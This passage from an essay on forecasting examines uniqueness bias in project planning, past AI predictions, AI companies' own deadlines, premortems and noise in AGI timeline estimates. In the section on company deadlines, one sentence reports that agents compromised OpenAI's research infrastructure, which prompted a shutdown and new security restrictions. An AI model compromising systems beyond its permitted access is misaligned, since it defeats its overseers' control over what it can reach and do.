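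A further problem is that the scale described a 7 as a project that was unique to parts of the team, users or project leaders. A manager who chose 7 on that basis was making a claim about local experience, which a precedent elsewhere in the industry doesn't refute. Looking for precedents is a fairer test of the ratings for the 23 projects that scored 9 or 10. Most of these replaced complex old computer systems, which many organisations have done.

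The authors also conclude that perceived and actual uniqueness are uncorrelated. They could not have measured this, because they checked only the projects with high ratings and classed none of them as unique. Without any truly unique projects, the study also can't show what happens when a manager correctly believes that a project is unique.

### Apollo and text messaging

Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and argue that almost no project is truly unique. They include even the most obvious counterexample, the Apollo programme, which landed the first people on the Moon. James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the programme, criticised people who saw it as exceptional. He wrote that the basic knowledge, technology and resources for the job "already existed". Flyvbjerg and colleagues add that NASA could draw on hundreds of earlier American and Soviet spaceflights.

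Webb's words date from 1969, the year of the landing. When President Kennedy set the goal in May 1961, only one American had flown in space, for about fifteen minutes. Nobody had yet joined two spacecraft in orbit, a step the Moon landings later relied on. Much of the experience that made Apollo look ordinary in 1969 came from the programme itself and the flights that prepared for it, so a forecaster in 1961 could not have used it.

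Apollo's budget supports caution more than it supports the claim that precedents exist. According to Flyvbjerg, NASA's engineers first estimated $10 billion, then raised the figure to $13 billion after their superiors objected that it assumed everything would work. NASA's leaders increased it to $20 billion, and the programme stayed within that budget. The last increase was 54%, about the size of Flyvbjerg's uplifts for railways. But experienced managers chose it by judgement, since there were no finished Moon programmes to calculate it from.

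The other example comes from a conference for IT leaders, where someone whose company had helped invent text messaging suggested that it was a unique project. The app took only a few weeks to develop, and nobody foresaw how popular it would become. Others objected that the telegraph, telephone, fax machine and early internet were all precedents. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that studying how those technologies spread would have prepared the inventors for slow growth followed by rapid growth.

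But everything on that list caught on. AT&T's commercial videophone service, launched in 1970, was about as similar to texting as the fax machine was, and it failed. An inventor who included such failures would have learned that texting might spread quickly or might not spread at all. That is useful for deciding how much to invest, but it doesn't help much in predicting how many messages people will send, or when.

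Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that hundreds of managers on their courses have tried to name a truly unique project, and that no group has agreed on one. This is unsurprising if anyone can reject a candidate by pointing out a similarity, because every project resembles another in some way. The exercise is a good way to make people look for precedents, but a forecaster needs finished projects that resemble the new one in whatever determines its cost or duration.

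### Precedents for the parts and for the whole

Flyvbjerg and colleagues advise managers who can't find a similar project to break their own into parts. A project leader at an international bank did this with large IT programmes that had seemed unique. Teams planning to move to a new system asked people who had made such moves before, and teams setting up a test environment asked others how long theirs had taken. This helps with the separate tasks, but whether it gives a reliable forecast for the whole project depends on how much can go wrong when the parts are combined.

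RAND's *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) analysed 106 cost estimates for 40 pioneer chemical plants. It measured the share of each plant's cost that went on technology nobody had used commercially, rather than asking managers how unique the plant felt. Estimates fell further below actual costs as that share rose (the share had a correlation of −0.53 with the ratio of estimated to actual cost). In the study's full model, every additional 10% of the investment that went into new technology lowered the ratio by about 3 percentage points.

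They also counted how many proven steps each plant was combining for the first time. That number had a correlation of only −0.12 with the ratio, which could easily be due to chance. In these plants, new parts were a much bigger problem than new combinations of old parts, which supports the advice to look for precedents piece by piece. It also means that managers who correctly recognise that their technology is new should expect a larger overrun.

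Later figures from IPA, the consultancy Merrow went on to found, are less reassuring. The insurer New Energy Risk reports in its summary, *A Healthy Check-In with F.O.A.K. Reality*, that each new combination of proven technologies adds about 2.7% to cost growth and half a month to start-up. The figures are second-hand, so they deserve less weight than RAND's published results, but a plant with many new combinations could face a substantial overrun even when every part is familiar.

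How the parts are connected seems to matter. IPA's *The Lost Art of Technology Innovation in the Process Industry* warns that companies run into major trouble if they skip a pilot plant for the whole process when it has more than a certain number of continuously linked steps. Some have abandoned finished plants that never made a sellable product. Processes with breaks between the steps need such a pilot less, presumably because a fault in one step is less likely to disrupt the next. By the same logic, precedents for the parts should be most informative when the parts have little effect on one another.

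In *Readiness to Proceed for First-of-a-Kind Projects*, a committee of the US National Academies takes a position almost opposite to Flyvbjerg's. It argues that some projects really are unique and allow no direct historical comparison, and that joining off-the-shelf components into a new system can itself be unprecedented. Yet the committee still recommends analogies with earlier projects. It wants one group to estimate the cost from the project's details and a separate group to estimate it from statistics on other projects, with neither having a stake in the result. If the two estimates are far apart, the committee says, managers should find out why before they go ahead.

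## Does uniqueness bias discredit forecasts that AGI is near?

People who expect AGI within a few years usually think that AI differs in some important way from technologies that took decades to arrive. Many of the managers in Flyvbjerg's study said something similar about their software. A sceptic could therefore argue:

1. People who think their project is unique underestimate how long it will take.
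2. People who expect AGI soon say that AI is unlike earlier technologies.
3. Earlier predictions of AGI gave dates that were too early.
4. Forecasters should therefore move today's near dates later.

This version is a reconstruction from the research on projects, because the better-known critics of near dates don't use Flyvbjerg's term. An unsigned online reference work, the *You On AI Encyclopedia*, does apply the term to AI, but it isn't an authoritative source, and there is no sign that Flyvbjerg was involved in it. The same website has a book, *Bent Flyvbjerg — On AI*, in which an AI imitates his thinking, with a note that he neither wrote nor endorsed it.

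Parts of the argument appear in published work. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, had come across the view that people have over-hyped AI so often that current projections are probably too optimistic as well. *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, by the management scholars Hamel and Zanini (2026), includes AGI by 2027 among the "relentless" proclamations of the past three years. Claims that AI is different are also easy to find. For example, the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* warns that some sceptics "may underestimate the unique characteristics of current AI progress".

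The argument is weak against forecasts by outsiders, but much stronger against the dates that AI companies set for themselves.

### Predictions of AI since the 1950s

The sceptic's best evidence is the record of past predictions. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and reduced each to a single year. Experts often disagreed by fifty years, and their predictions looked no different from those of journalists and other amateurs. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

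A date about twenty years away is convenient because it is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important but far enough away that nobody will check it during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

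Some early forecasts were badly wrong. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* records that it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off explosive growth in science around 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, 16 years later than his earlier date.

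Disappointment led to cuts in funding, which researchers call AI winters. The American government stopped funding machine translation research after a 1966 report found no prospect of useful results. In the 1970s the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Companies then began to sell expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988 before it too collapsed.

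However, the history is less one-sided than people often suggest. Muehlhauser checked the original sources and concluded that the 1980s boom was mainly about useful, narrow programs. A search for forecasts to include in one collection found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Muehlhauser also found that some famous quotations are unreliable. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

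Muehlhauser is also unsure that Simon meant human-level AI when he wrote that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a man can do. Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But comparative advantage explains why people might keep some jobs even if machines could do all of them, so Simon may well have meant his prediction literally.

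A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of what the whole field thought. About 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. The first two groups were wrong, because human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, but the largest group has not yet been proven wrong.

Lists of failed predictions also leave out the successes. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive, has 37 forecasts from 1958 to 2026 and includes only those that have failed or are still open. Such a list can't be used to estimate how often forecasters are wrong, or how often they underestimate progress, as they did in 2021 and 2022. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes errors in both directions. AI could write simple sorting programs in 2021, five years before experts had expected, but it failed to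 beat the best human players of Angry Birds by 2020, as they had predicted it would.

The record also doesn't show how much to adjust a forecast. Simon's chess forecast was off by a factor of four, or by thirty years. Someone who now expects AGI in two years could multiply that wait by four and get 2034, or add thirty years and get 2058. We can't tell from one chess forecast which correction is better, and multiplying by four still leaves AGI fairly close.

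### A lack of precedents widens the forecast

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that everyone should be much less certain about when AI would arrive, not that it would arrive later than people thought.

Suppose one forecaster is 90% sure that AGI will arrive within four years, and another is 90% sure that it is more than 20 years away. Both realise that they have no close precedents, so they keep their median dates but double the spread around them. If each forecast is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where half the median wait is as likely as twice the median wait, each forecaster's confidence falls to

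Φ(1.28 / 2) ≈ 74%

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x standard deviations from the mean, and Φ(1.28) is about 90%. The correction makes the first forecaster less sure that AGI is near, as the sceptic wants, but it makes the second equally less sure that AGI is far away. It doesn't change the date by which AGI has even odds of arriving, though it does lengthen the average wait, because AGI could be delayed by centuries but can't arrive before today.

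Whether project statistics help also depends on what AGI still needs. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning hard work and money, from insight. People predict grind fairly well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but their announced dates are rarely absurd. Insight is much harder to date. One of their examples was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which AI helped to prove fourteen years later, in November 2026. The record of late projects is a good reason to add some time to a forecast if AGI needs only more engineering of a familiar kind, but it is of little use if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

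*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* responds to the same uncertainty by recommending some safety measures that developers can apply at any time, alongside research that may take many years to produce results. It treats a broad range of dates as plausible, including dates before the end of this decade, for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

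### Sceptics can claim uniqueness too

Some people think machines will never match human intelligence, which is also a claim of uniqueness. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas based such a claim on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains a true statement the system can't prove. Lucas argued that a person can see that the statement is true, so the human mind must be more than a machine.

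Armstrong and Sotala point out that nobody has written down the equivalent statement for a human being, so we can't be sure people would recognise it as true. People also hold inconsistent beliefs and cope with them. Lucas's argument assumes that a real computer program is more like a perfect formal system than like a person, which is far from obvious.

But most people who expect a long wait don't believe anything like this. They think current methods lack something important, or that investors will lose patience before anyone finds it. Neither belief implies that the human mind is unique, so accusing these sceptics of uniqueness bias would be as careless as accusing everyone who expects AGI soon.

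### When denying the bias counts as proof of it

The *You On AI Encyclopedia* goes further and treats the claim that AI has no reference class as evidence of the bias. Nobody could then defend a forecast that AGI is near by pointing out how AI differs from earlier technologies, because each difference they cited would count as more evidence of bias.

Yudkowsky had already parodied this move in *The Outside View's Domain*, where Plato dismisses every difference between death and sleep as an excuse. A sceptic asks how the Wright brothers' aeroplane could have flown when every earlier flying machine had failed. Plato replies that things may sometimes happen for the first time, but we can't predict them. By this rule, he would have dismissed even a correct explanation of why the aeroplane would fly.

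We can make the problem more precise with Bayes' rule:

odds of bias after hearing the claim = odds before × P(claim | biased) / P(claim | right)

The claim "this case is different" is evidence of bias only if biased people are more likely to make it than people whose case really is different. If 90% of each group would make it, the likelihood ratio is 1, and hearing the claim should not change our estimate of whether the speaker is biased.

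The encyclopedia objects that people can defend "this time is different" forever by putting each past failure in another category. That is a fair objection to vague claims, but others can check a claim that names a specific difference that would explain the earlier failures. For example, programs in the 1960s worked on carefully simplified problems and then failed on larger ones. Anyone who says today's systems are different should therefore be able to show that they do useful work outside demonstrations, and should change their mind if the systems stop improving at it.

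The best early critics of AI saw that the methods of the day were inadequate by looking at how the programs worked, without needing a reference class. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in a report for RAND. AI researchers hardly responded at the time. Muehlhauser expected to find the report unconvincing but judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suspected that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job. That fairly describes the neural networks that now do both tasks.

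### Forecasting other people's work

There is little direct support for the sceptic's claim that people who see their project as unique underestimate how long it will take. The study of 219 IT projects found no link between perceived uniqueness and delay. The planning fallacy would be a better basis for the sceptic's argument, but it describes how people forecast their own work. Armstrong and Sotala cite research suggesting that people often estimate a project's length quite well when they are not directly involved in it.

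Many people who forecast AGI are not trying to build it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped to write *AI 2027*, may be wrong, but he has no product schedule to be optimistic about. In his post *My AI Opinions*, he puts the chance of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He leaves room for dates after 2045 partly because some smart people think AI is a normal technology. He also prefers the later dates among the AI Futures Project's forecasts, in part for what he calls "cowardly Outside View reasons".

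AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that people working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. The planning fallacy could explain this gap, but so could greater expertise, or a tendency for people who think AGI is near to choose to work on it. In the same data, futurists were slightly more optimistic than the people working on AGI, although the samples were small. If most of the futurists were not building AGI, the planning fallacy can't explain their optimism.

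Planners' dates also tend to slip as work goes on, whereas forecasts of AGI have recently moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates of the time until AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five. Forecasters may have overreacted to impressive products, but that would be a different mistake from the planners'.

Outsiders have biases too, and some of these led people to dismiss AI altogether. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) recalls leaving a 2015 conference, when he was a journalist, worried that people who could be helping the world's poorest were preoccupied with a technology that didn't exist. He assumed that mainstream institutions would already be responding if AI were so important, and he distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He now thinks he was plainly wrong and has much more trust in the people he dismissed.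 Among other successes, he cites Ajeya Cotra's and Peter Wildeford's predictions for AI in 2025, which were very accurate except that they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn.

Matthews now works for Cotra's former employer, so he isn't a neutral judge. The successes he lists are a good reason to take these people seriously, but they concern AI's importance and its progress over a year or two, and none of them is a correct forecast of when AGI will arrive.

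### AI companies' own deadlines

AI companies forecast their own work, so the planning fallacy applies to them directly. They also have an interest in promising early success. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI skews debates about how AI affects society. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Russell's Teapot* accuses chief executives of making unfalsifiable predictions to keep investors enthralled.

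The second accusation is hard to test because it covers warnings of human extinction as well as promises, but some warnings fit it poorly. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that when OpenAI described its progress in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. These requests seem unlikely to attract investors, although they don't show that the company's dates are realistic.

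AI research began with an optimistic proposal for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave the field its name. The proposal suggested that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer. *AI prediction case study 1* therefore classes it as a plan, but warns that hindsight makes such failures look more obvious than they were. The table lists some later deadlines.

| Set by | Goal | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
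|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI project, 1963 | A fully intelligent machine | About 1973 | Missed |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1981 | Intelligent computers | About 1991 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, August 2025 | Release of xAI's Grok 5 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, November 2025 | Release of Grok 5 | End of March 2026 | Missed |
| xAI, spring 2026 | Release of V9-Medium | Mid-June 2026 | Still in private testing on 28 June |
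| OpenAI, October 2025 | An "intern-level" AI research assistant | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Modest discoveries by AI | 2026 | Exceeded |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |

The table can't show how often AI companies meet their deadlines, because these deadlines are not a random sample. Companies publicise the dates they want people to notice, journalists follow up the ones that involve famous people, and one company accounts for three of the misses. A fair test would record every dated promise before anyone knows the outcome.

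Grok 5 looks like an ordinary late project. IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* (2026) reports that Musk first promised it by the end of 2025, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. According to Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*, the model had been delayed several times by the time SpaceX, which had bought xAI, was selling shares to the public, and no outsider knew when it would be released. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Musk predicted Grok 5 would surpass a leading Anthropic model within "2 or 3 months". If it comes out by then, it will have taken 17 or 18 months from his first promise instead of five. Musk had also put the chance that Grok 5 would achieve AGI at 10% and rising, so each delay postponed his earliest date for AGI.

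The smaller V9 model was also delayed, even after its training was finished. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026) reports that xAI finished training it in May and aimed to release it in mid-June, but was still testing a version inside Musk's companies at the end of June.

A long run of missed dates doesn't show that a goal is impossible. Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that Tesla's cars would drive themselves within about a year. *Musk's Big AI Week* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the investor Cathie Wood took an unsupervised ride in one in June 2026. Adding several years to each of Musk's dates would have produced much better forecasts than either believing him or concluding that the cars would never drive themselves.

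OpenAI has done better with its recent goals. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in October 2025 called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

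This definition doesn't say how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. From March to August, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't contradict the announcement. But a goal with no required success rate is much easier to meet on time than a railway's opening date.

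OpenAI was also too cautious in predicting when AI would make scientific discoveries, even though it has good reasons to exaggerate. The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice* reports that in November 2025 the company expected AI to make modest discoveries by 2026 and more significant ones by 2028. AI then solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026.

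The 2028 goal is much more demanding. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 13% in March. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), rose 3.6-fold in those seven months. If the odds keep rising at that rate, agents will complete about 92% of such tasks by March 2028. The date is therefore not absurd, but a researcher also has to choose which problems to pursue and work on them for months. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide which results to follow up.

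OpenAI has already had the kind of trouble that schedules tend to leave out. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused one type of training on the models it planned to release. In August, new security restrictions cut the computing power for its most advanced models by a further 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so total use hardly changed. The company still announced its research intern on time, but a similar interruption in early 2028 would leave less time to recover.

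Adding time to a company's own deadline is a sensible default, especially if the company has missed similar dates before. That correction doesn't apply directly to the arrival of AGI, because only one company has to succeed. If five companies each have an independent 20% chance of building AGI by a certain date, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, even though each company will probably be late. In practice their chances aren't independent, since a chip shortage or an agreed pause would delay all five.

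## Can a premortem improve an AI timeline forecast?

In a premortem, a group assumes that its plan or forecast has failed and writes down why. Unlike adding time to a deadline, this exercise looks for what might cause delays. In experiments, premortems have made people less confident and helped them think of more problems, but none of these experiments shows that premortems make forecasts more accurate.

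### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem for project teams. According to McKinsey Quarterly, a team is usually most harmonious when a project begins, so raising problems can seem disloyal. Klein therefore made finding problems the team's task. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the steps, and *The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service handout based on Klein's 2003 book, adds some practical details.

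The team first learns the plan. The leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. In the handout's version, the leader looks into a crystal ball that shows a total disaster but not its cause. Everyone spends three minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally think unwise to mention. The project manager reads out one reason, the others each add a different one, and they keep taking turns until a facilitator has recorded them all.

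The team then deals with the two or three most worrying problems and arranges another meeting about the rest. Every three or four months, it reviews the list to check whether any of the problems are starting to appear.

In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The story illustrates how the method is supposed to work, but Klein chose it, so we can't use it to estimate how often a premortem finds anything so useful.

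### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%, citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins, in *The premortem*, compares the claim with the study and finds that it measured how many reasons people gave. People who imagined that an event had definitely occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

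Someone who would otherwise have listed ten reasons might therefore list thirteen, and the extra three could be important or trivial. Later writers have stretched the claim further. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a paper about a health clinic, describes the 30% as a gain in accuracy at identifying future outcomes. The 1989 study doesn't support that description, which would be a strong reason to use premortems in forecasting if it were true.

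### Does a premortem improve judgement?

There is better evidence that premortems reduce confidence. According to ISCRAM's *Proceedings Book of Abstracts*, Klein, Elizabeth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people in 2010 to evaluate a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, while others wrote a critique, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or served as a baseline group. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than any of the alternatives. According to Collins, its effect was about twice that of either kind of list. After people proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. This recovery makes sense for a plan, which a team can improve, but a forecaster who thinks of a reason for delay can't remove it and has to change the forecast.

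In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) had 53 students evaluate a university's plan to give people five days to change their passwords after a security breach. Students who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, group premortems reduced confidence no more than individual ones. This is mildly encouraging for a forecaster who works alone, although such a small experiment could have missed a real difference.

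Being less confident helps only people who were too confident, and what they do next also matters. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) ran four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball and fantasy football results or set goals. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but it also made people more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely to act on what they had written, for example by doing research or updating a prediction.

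Teams can also list problems without changing their plans much. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams on a year-long project. The teams thought of 17.8 reasons for failure on average. One of the main themes was that their games were too complex, but few teams simplified them.

The best evidence that premortems produce good reasons, not just more reasons, is an experiment by Gallop in *How to Catch a Black Swan*. Small teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. Some teams brainstormed and others did a premortem. A panel of experts judged the risks without knowing which method had produced them. Because the plan came from a real project, the panel could also compare the lists with what had gone wrong. The premortem teams found more risks that were both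 creative and plausible, and they were better at finding the serious problems that the original planners had missed. But there were only about 20 teams, and the experiment didn't test whether they could estimate how likely each problem was, while an AI timeline is made up of such probabilities.

### Assuming failure in both directions

Forecasters need to adapt Klein's question because a project team mostly worries about failure, whereas a forecast date can be too early or too late. If Cotra had done an ordinary premortem on her 2052 median by assuming a long delay, she would probably have moved it later, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* now treats a date in the 2050s as implausibly late. Assuming instead that transformative AI had arrived by 2035 might have led her to question her low estimate of algorithmic progress.

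Some experimental evidence supports looking beyond one alternative. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes research on "consider the opposite", a technique for reducing overconfidence by explaining how things could have turned out differently. Hirt and Markman found that considering any alternative outcome, not only the opposite one, had similar benefits.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 85% by the end of 2040. They first imagine that it is the end of 2040 and AGI has not arrived, and spend a few minutes writing down why. Then, preferably on another day, they imagine that AGI arrived in 2027 and spend a few minutes writing down why it did.

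Current debates offer many reasons a forecast might prove wrong. In his list of AI opinions on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests that AI may improve more slowly near the top of the human range, where there is less training data. He also thinks it may be unable to learn continuously, and that a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 could hold it back. AI could also arrive sooner than forecast if it speeds up its own development, and he considers its ability to do so one of the biggest unknowns. Zvi Mowshowitz describes a widespread view that people are still needed mainly for their research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas, so progress could be very fast once AI matches their taste. He also notes that companies or governments might agree to slow AI development.

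The table groups these and other reasons by their underlying cause and gives each group a sign that the forecaster could check.

| Imagined outcome | Underlying cause | Reasons on the list | Sign to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI by 2040 | Current methods lack something important | AI stays weak at open-ended work; it stalls near the top of the human range; it can't learn lasting lessons on the job | At the end of 2027, expert reviewers still clearly reject AI's open-ended research papers |
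| No AGI by 2040 | Computing power stops growing quickly | Chips, electricity or money run short | The computation used in the largest training runs less than doubles in 2028 |
| No AGI by 2040 | People stop development | Companies or governments agree on a long pause | A binding limit that outsiders can verify |
| AGI in 2027 | AI greatly speeds up AI research | Agents do most of the work; their research taste catches up; better algorithms make up for scarce computing power | By mid-2027, outside researchers estimate that progress is three times its historical pace (METR's estimate for Anthropic was about two) |
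| AGI in 2027 | The forecaster watched the wrong evidence | Public tests had become too easy to measure the best systems; companies kept their strongest models to themselves | New, longer tests show far more ability than the old trend predicted |

A good sign has a date and a threshold, so the forecaster can't easily reinterpret it later. It should also be much more likely under one explanation than the others. "AI still makes mistakes" is a poor sign, because it will probably be true whether AGI is one year away or thirty.

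### Revising the probabilities

Most double counting happens when the forecaster turns the list into numbers. Suppose the forecaster sees a 12% chance that a gap in current methods prevents AGI until after 2040, a 6% chance that a shortage of computing power does so, and a 6% chance that a pause does. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) If the three causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them prevents AGI is

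1 − 0.88 × 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 22%

The first cause covers three reasons on the list. Someone who treated each of them as a separate 12% risk would count one problem three times and get 1 − 0.88³ × 0.94² ≈ 40% instead of 22%. Even 22% may be too high, because the causes can still overlap. For instance, if AI's abilities disappoint investors, spending on computing power will probably fall too.

The forecaster should replace the original 15% with the new 22% rather than add the two, because they presumably had some of these risks in mind already and the sum would count those risks twice.

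The chance of AGI in 2027 has to be calculated differently, because a single obstacle could be enough to delay AGI, while a very early arrival needs several things to go right in turn. The forecaster might give a 40% chance that AI research reaches three times its historical pace by mid-2027. If it does, there might be a 50% chance that AI can replace a company's whole research staff within a few months, and then a 60% chance that such AI can do virtually every other cognitive task by the end of the year. Multiplying these gives 12%. The table's last row doesn't change this figure, because it explains why the forecaster might be surprised rather than why AGI would arrive.

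If the forecaster divides the remaining probability between the middle periods in the same proportions as before, the result is as follows.

| AGI arrives | Before the premortem | After |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 10% | 12% |
| 2028–2030 | 40% | 35% |
| 2031–2040 | 35% | 31% |
| After 2040 or never | 15% | 22% |

The median moves only from the end of 2030 to sometime in 2031, but both extremes become more likely. If the premortem had covered only delay, the 10% would have stayed the same and the median would have moved further.

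The forecaster can then use the signs to revise the forecast. Suppose reviewers still reject AI's open-ended papers at the end of 2027. The forecaster had judged this 90% likely if a gap in current methods will prevent AGI until after 2040, and 40% likely otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the odds of such a gap rise from 12:88 to about 27:88, so its probability rises from 12% to 23%. With no other new evidence, the chance of no AGI by 2040 rises from 22% to 32%.

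If agents also keep forgetting what they learned the week before, the forecaster should raise the 23% again, but probably by a smaller ratio. Applying the same ratio would raise it to 41%, which would be justified only if the two signs were independent once we know whether the gap exists. They probably aren't, since an agent that forgets its earlier work will also write worse papers.

### Published attempts

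Nobody seems to have published a full two-way premortem of an AI timeline. Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten comes close, because he gives his dates and then argues separately for earlier, later and very late arrival. For dates after 2045, he allows that he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything", which no list of specific reasons could cover. But he doesn't start by assuming that his forecast has failed, name signs that would change his mind, or say how far each argument moved his figures.

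The title of *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, could be the starting assumption of a premortem for anyone who expects AGI this decade. The post's reasons include the need for fundamental scientific breakthroughs, stock market investors' apparent doubts and AI's small effect on productivity. A forecaster could borrow these reasons, but the post defends a conclusion its author already holds, whereas a premortem tests one's own forecast.

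Zvi Mowshowitz applies similar reasoning to plans. He thinks a plan is bad if it would fail if superintelligence arrived in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case superintelligence takes longer. Planning may be the easiest use of a two-way premortem, because people can prepare for both outcomes without knowing exactly how likely each is.

### Reasons without frequencies

Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend premortems as a cure for uniqueness bias and include them among the main methods for taking the outside view. They didn't test this, and a premortem doesn't really provide an outside view. Participants may remember other projects, but the procedure doesn't require them to. Kahneman's textbook team could have listed many reasons for failure without learning how often such teams gave up. In the AGI example, the forecaster likewise used the premortem only to find things to estimate, and arrived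 at the 12% and 6% by judgement.

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely than it is. In the experiment by Keysor and colleagues, students who explained a plan's failure ended up less confident than those who explained the same plan's success, though neither group had learned anything new about it. A forecaster who imagines how AGI arrived in 2027 may likewise become too convinced that it will, particularly if the story is detailed, because each added detail makes the story easier to picture even though it can only make the whole less probable.

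A forecaster can limit this effect by writing down the probabilities before the exercise and asking for a specific reason for any change. The forecaster can also give the finished list, without the stories, to people who took no part in the exercise and have them estimate the probabilities separately.

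## How much of the disagreement about AGI dates is noise?

People who separately estimate the same probability usually give different answers. Some of the differences have good reasons, such as one person knowing something the others don't. The rest is noise, which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define in their 2021 book *Noise* as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. They recommend measuring it with a noise audit, which compares several people's independent judgements of the same case. Surveys of AI researchers already contain parts of such an audit, and they suggest that estimates of AGI dates are very noisy.

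### Bias and noise

Bias is the average error in a set of judgements, and noise is how much the errors vary. Kahneman and his co-authors combine them in one equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here means the standard deviation of the errors, and bias means their average. The guesses of Kahneman's textbook team ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 years, and the book took eight. Suppose three members guessed 1.5, 2 and 2.5 years. Their errors were 6.5, 6 and 5.5 years, so the mean squared error is 36.17. The square of the bias accounts for 36 of that and the square of the noise for 0.17, because the guesses were close together but all far too low.

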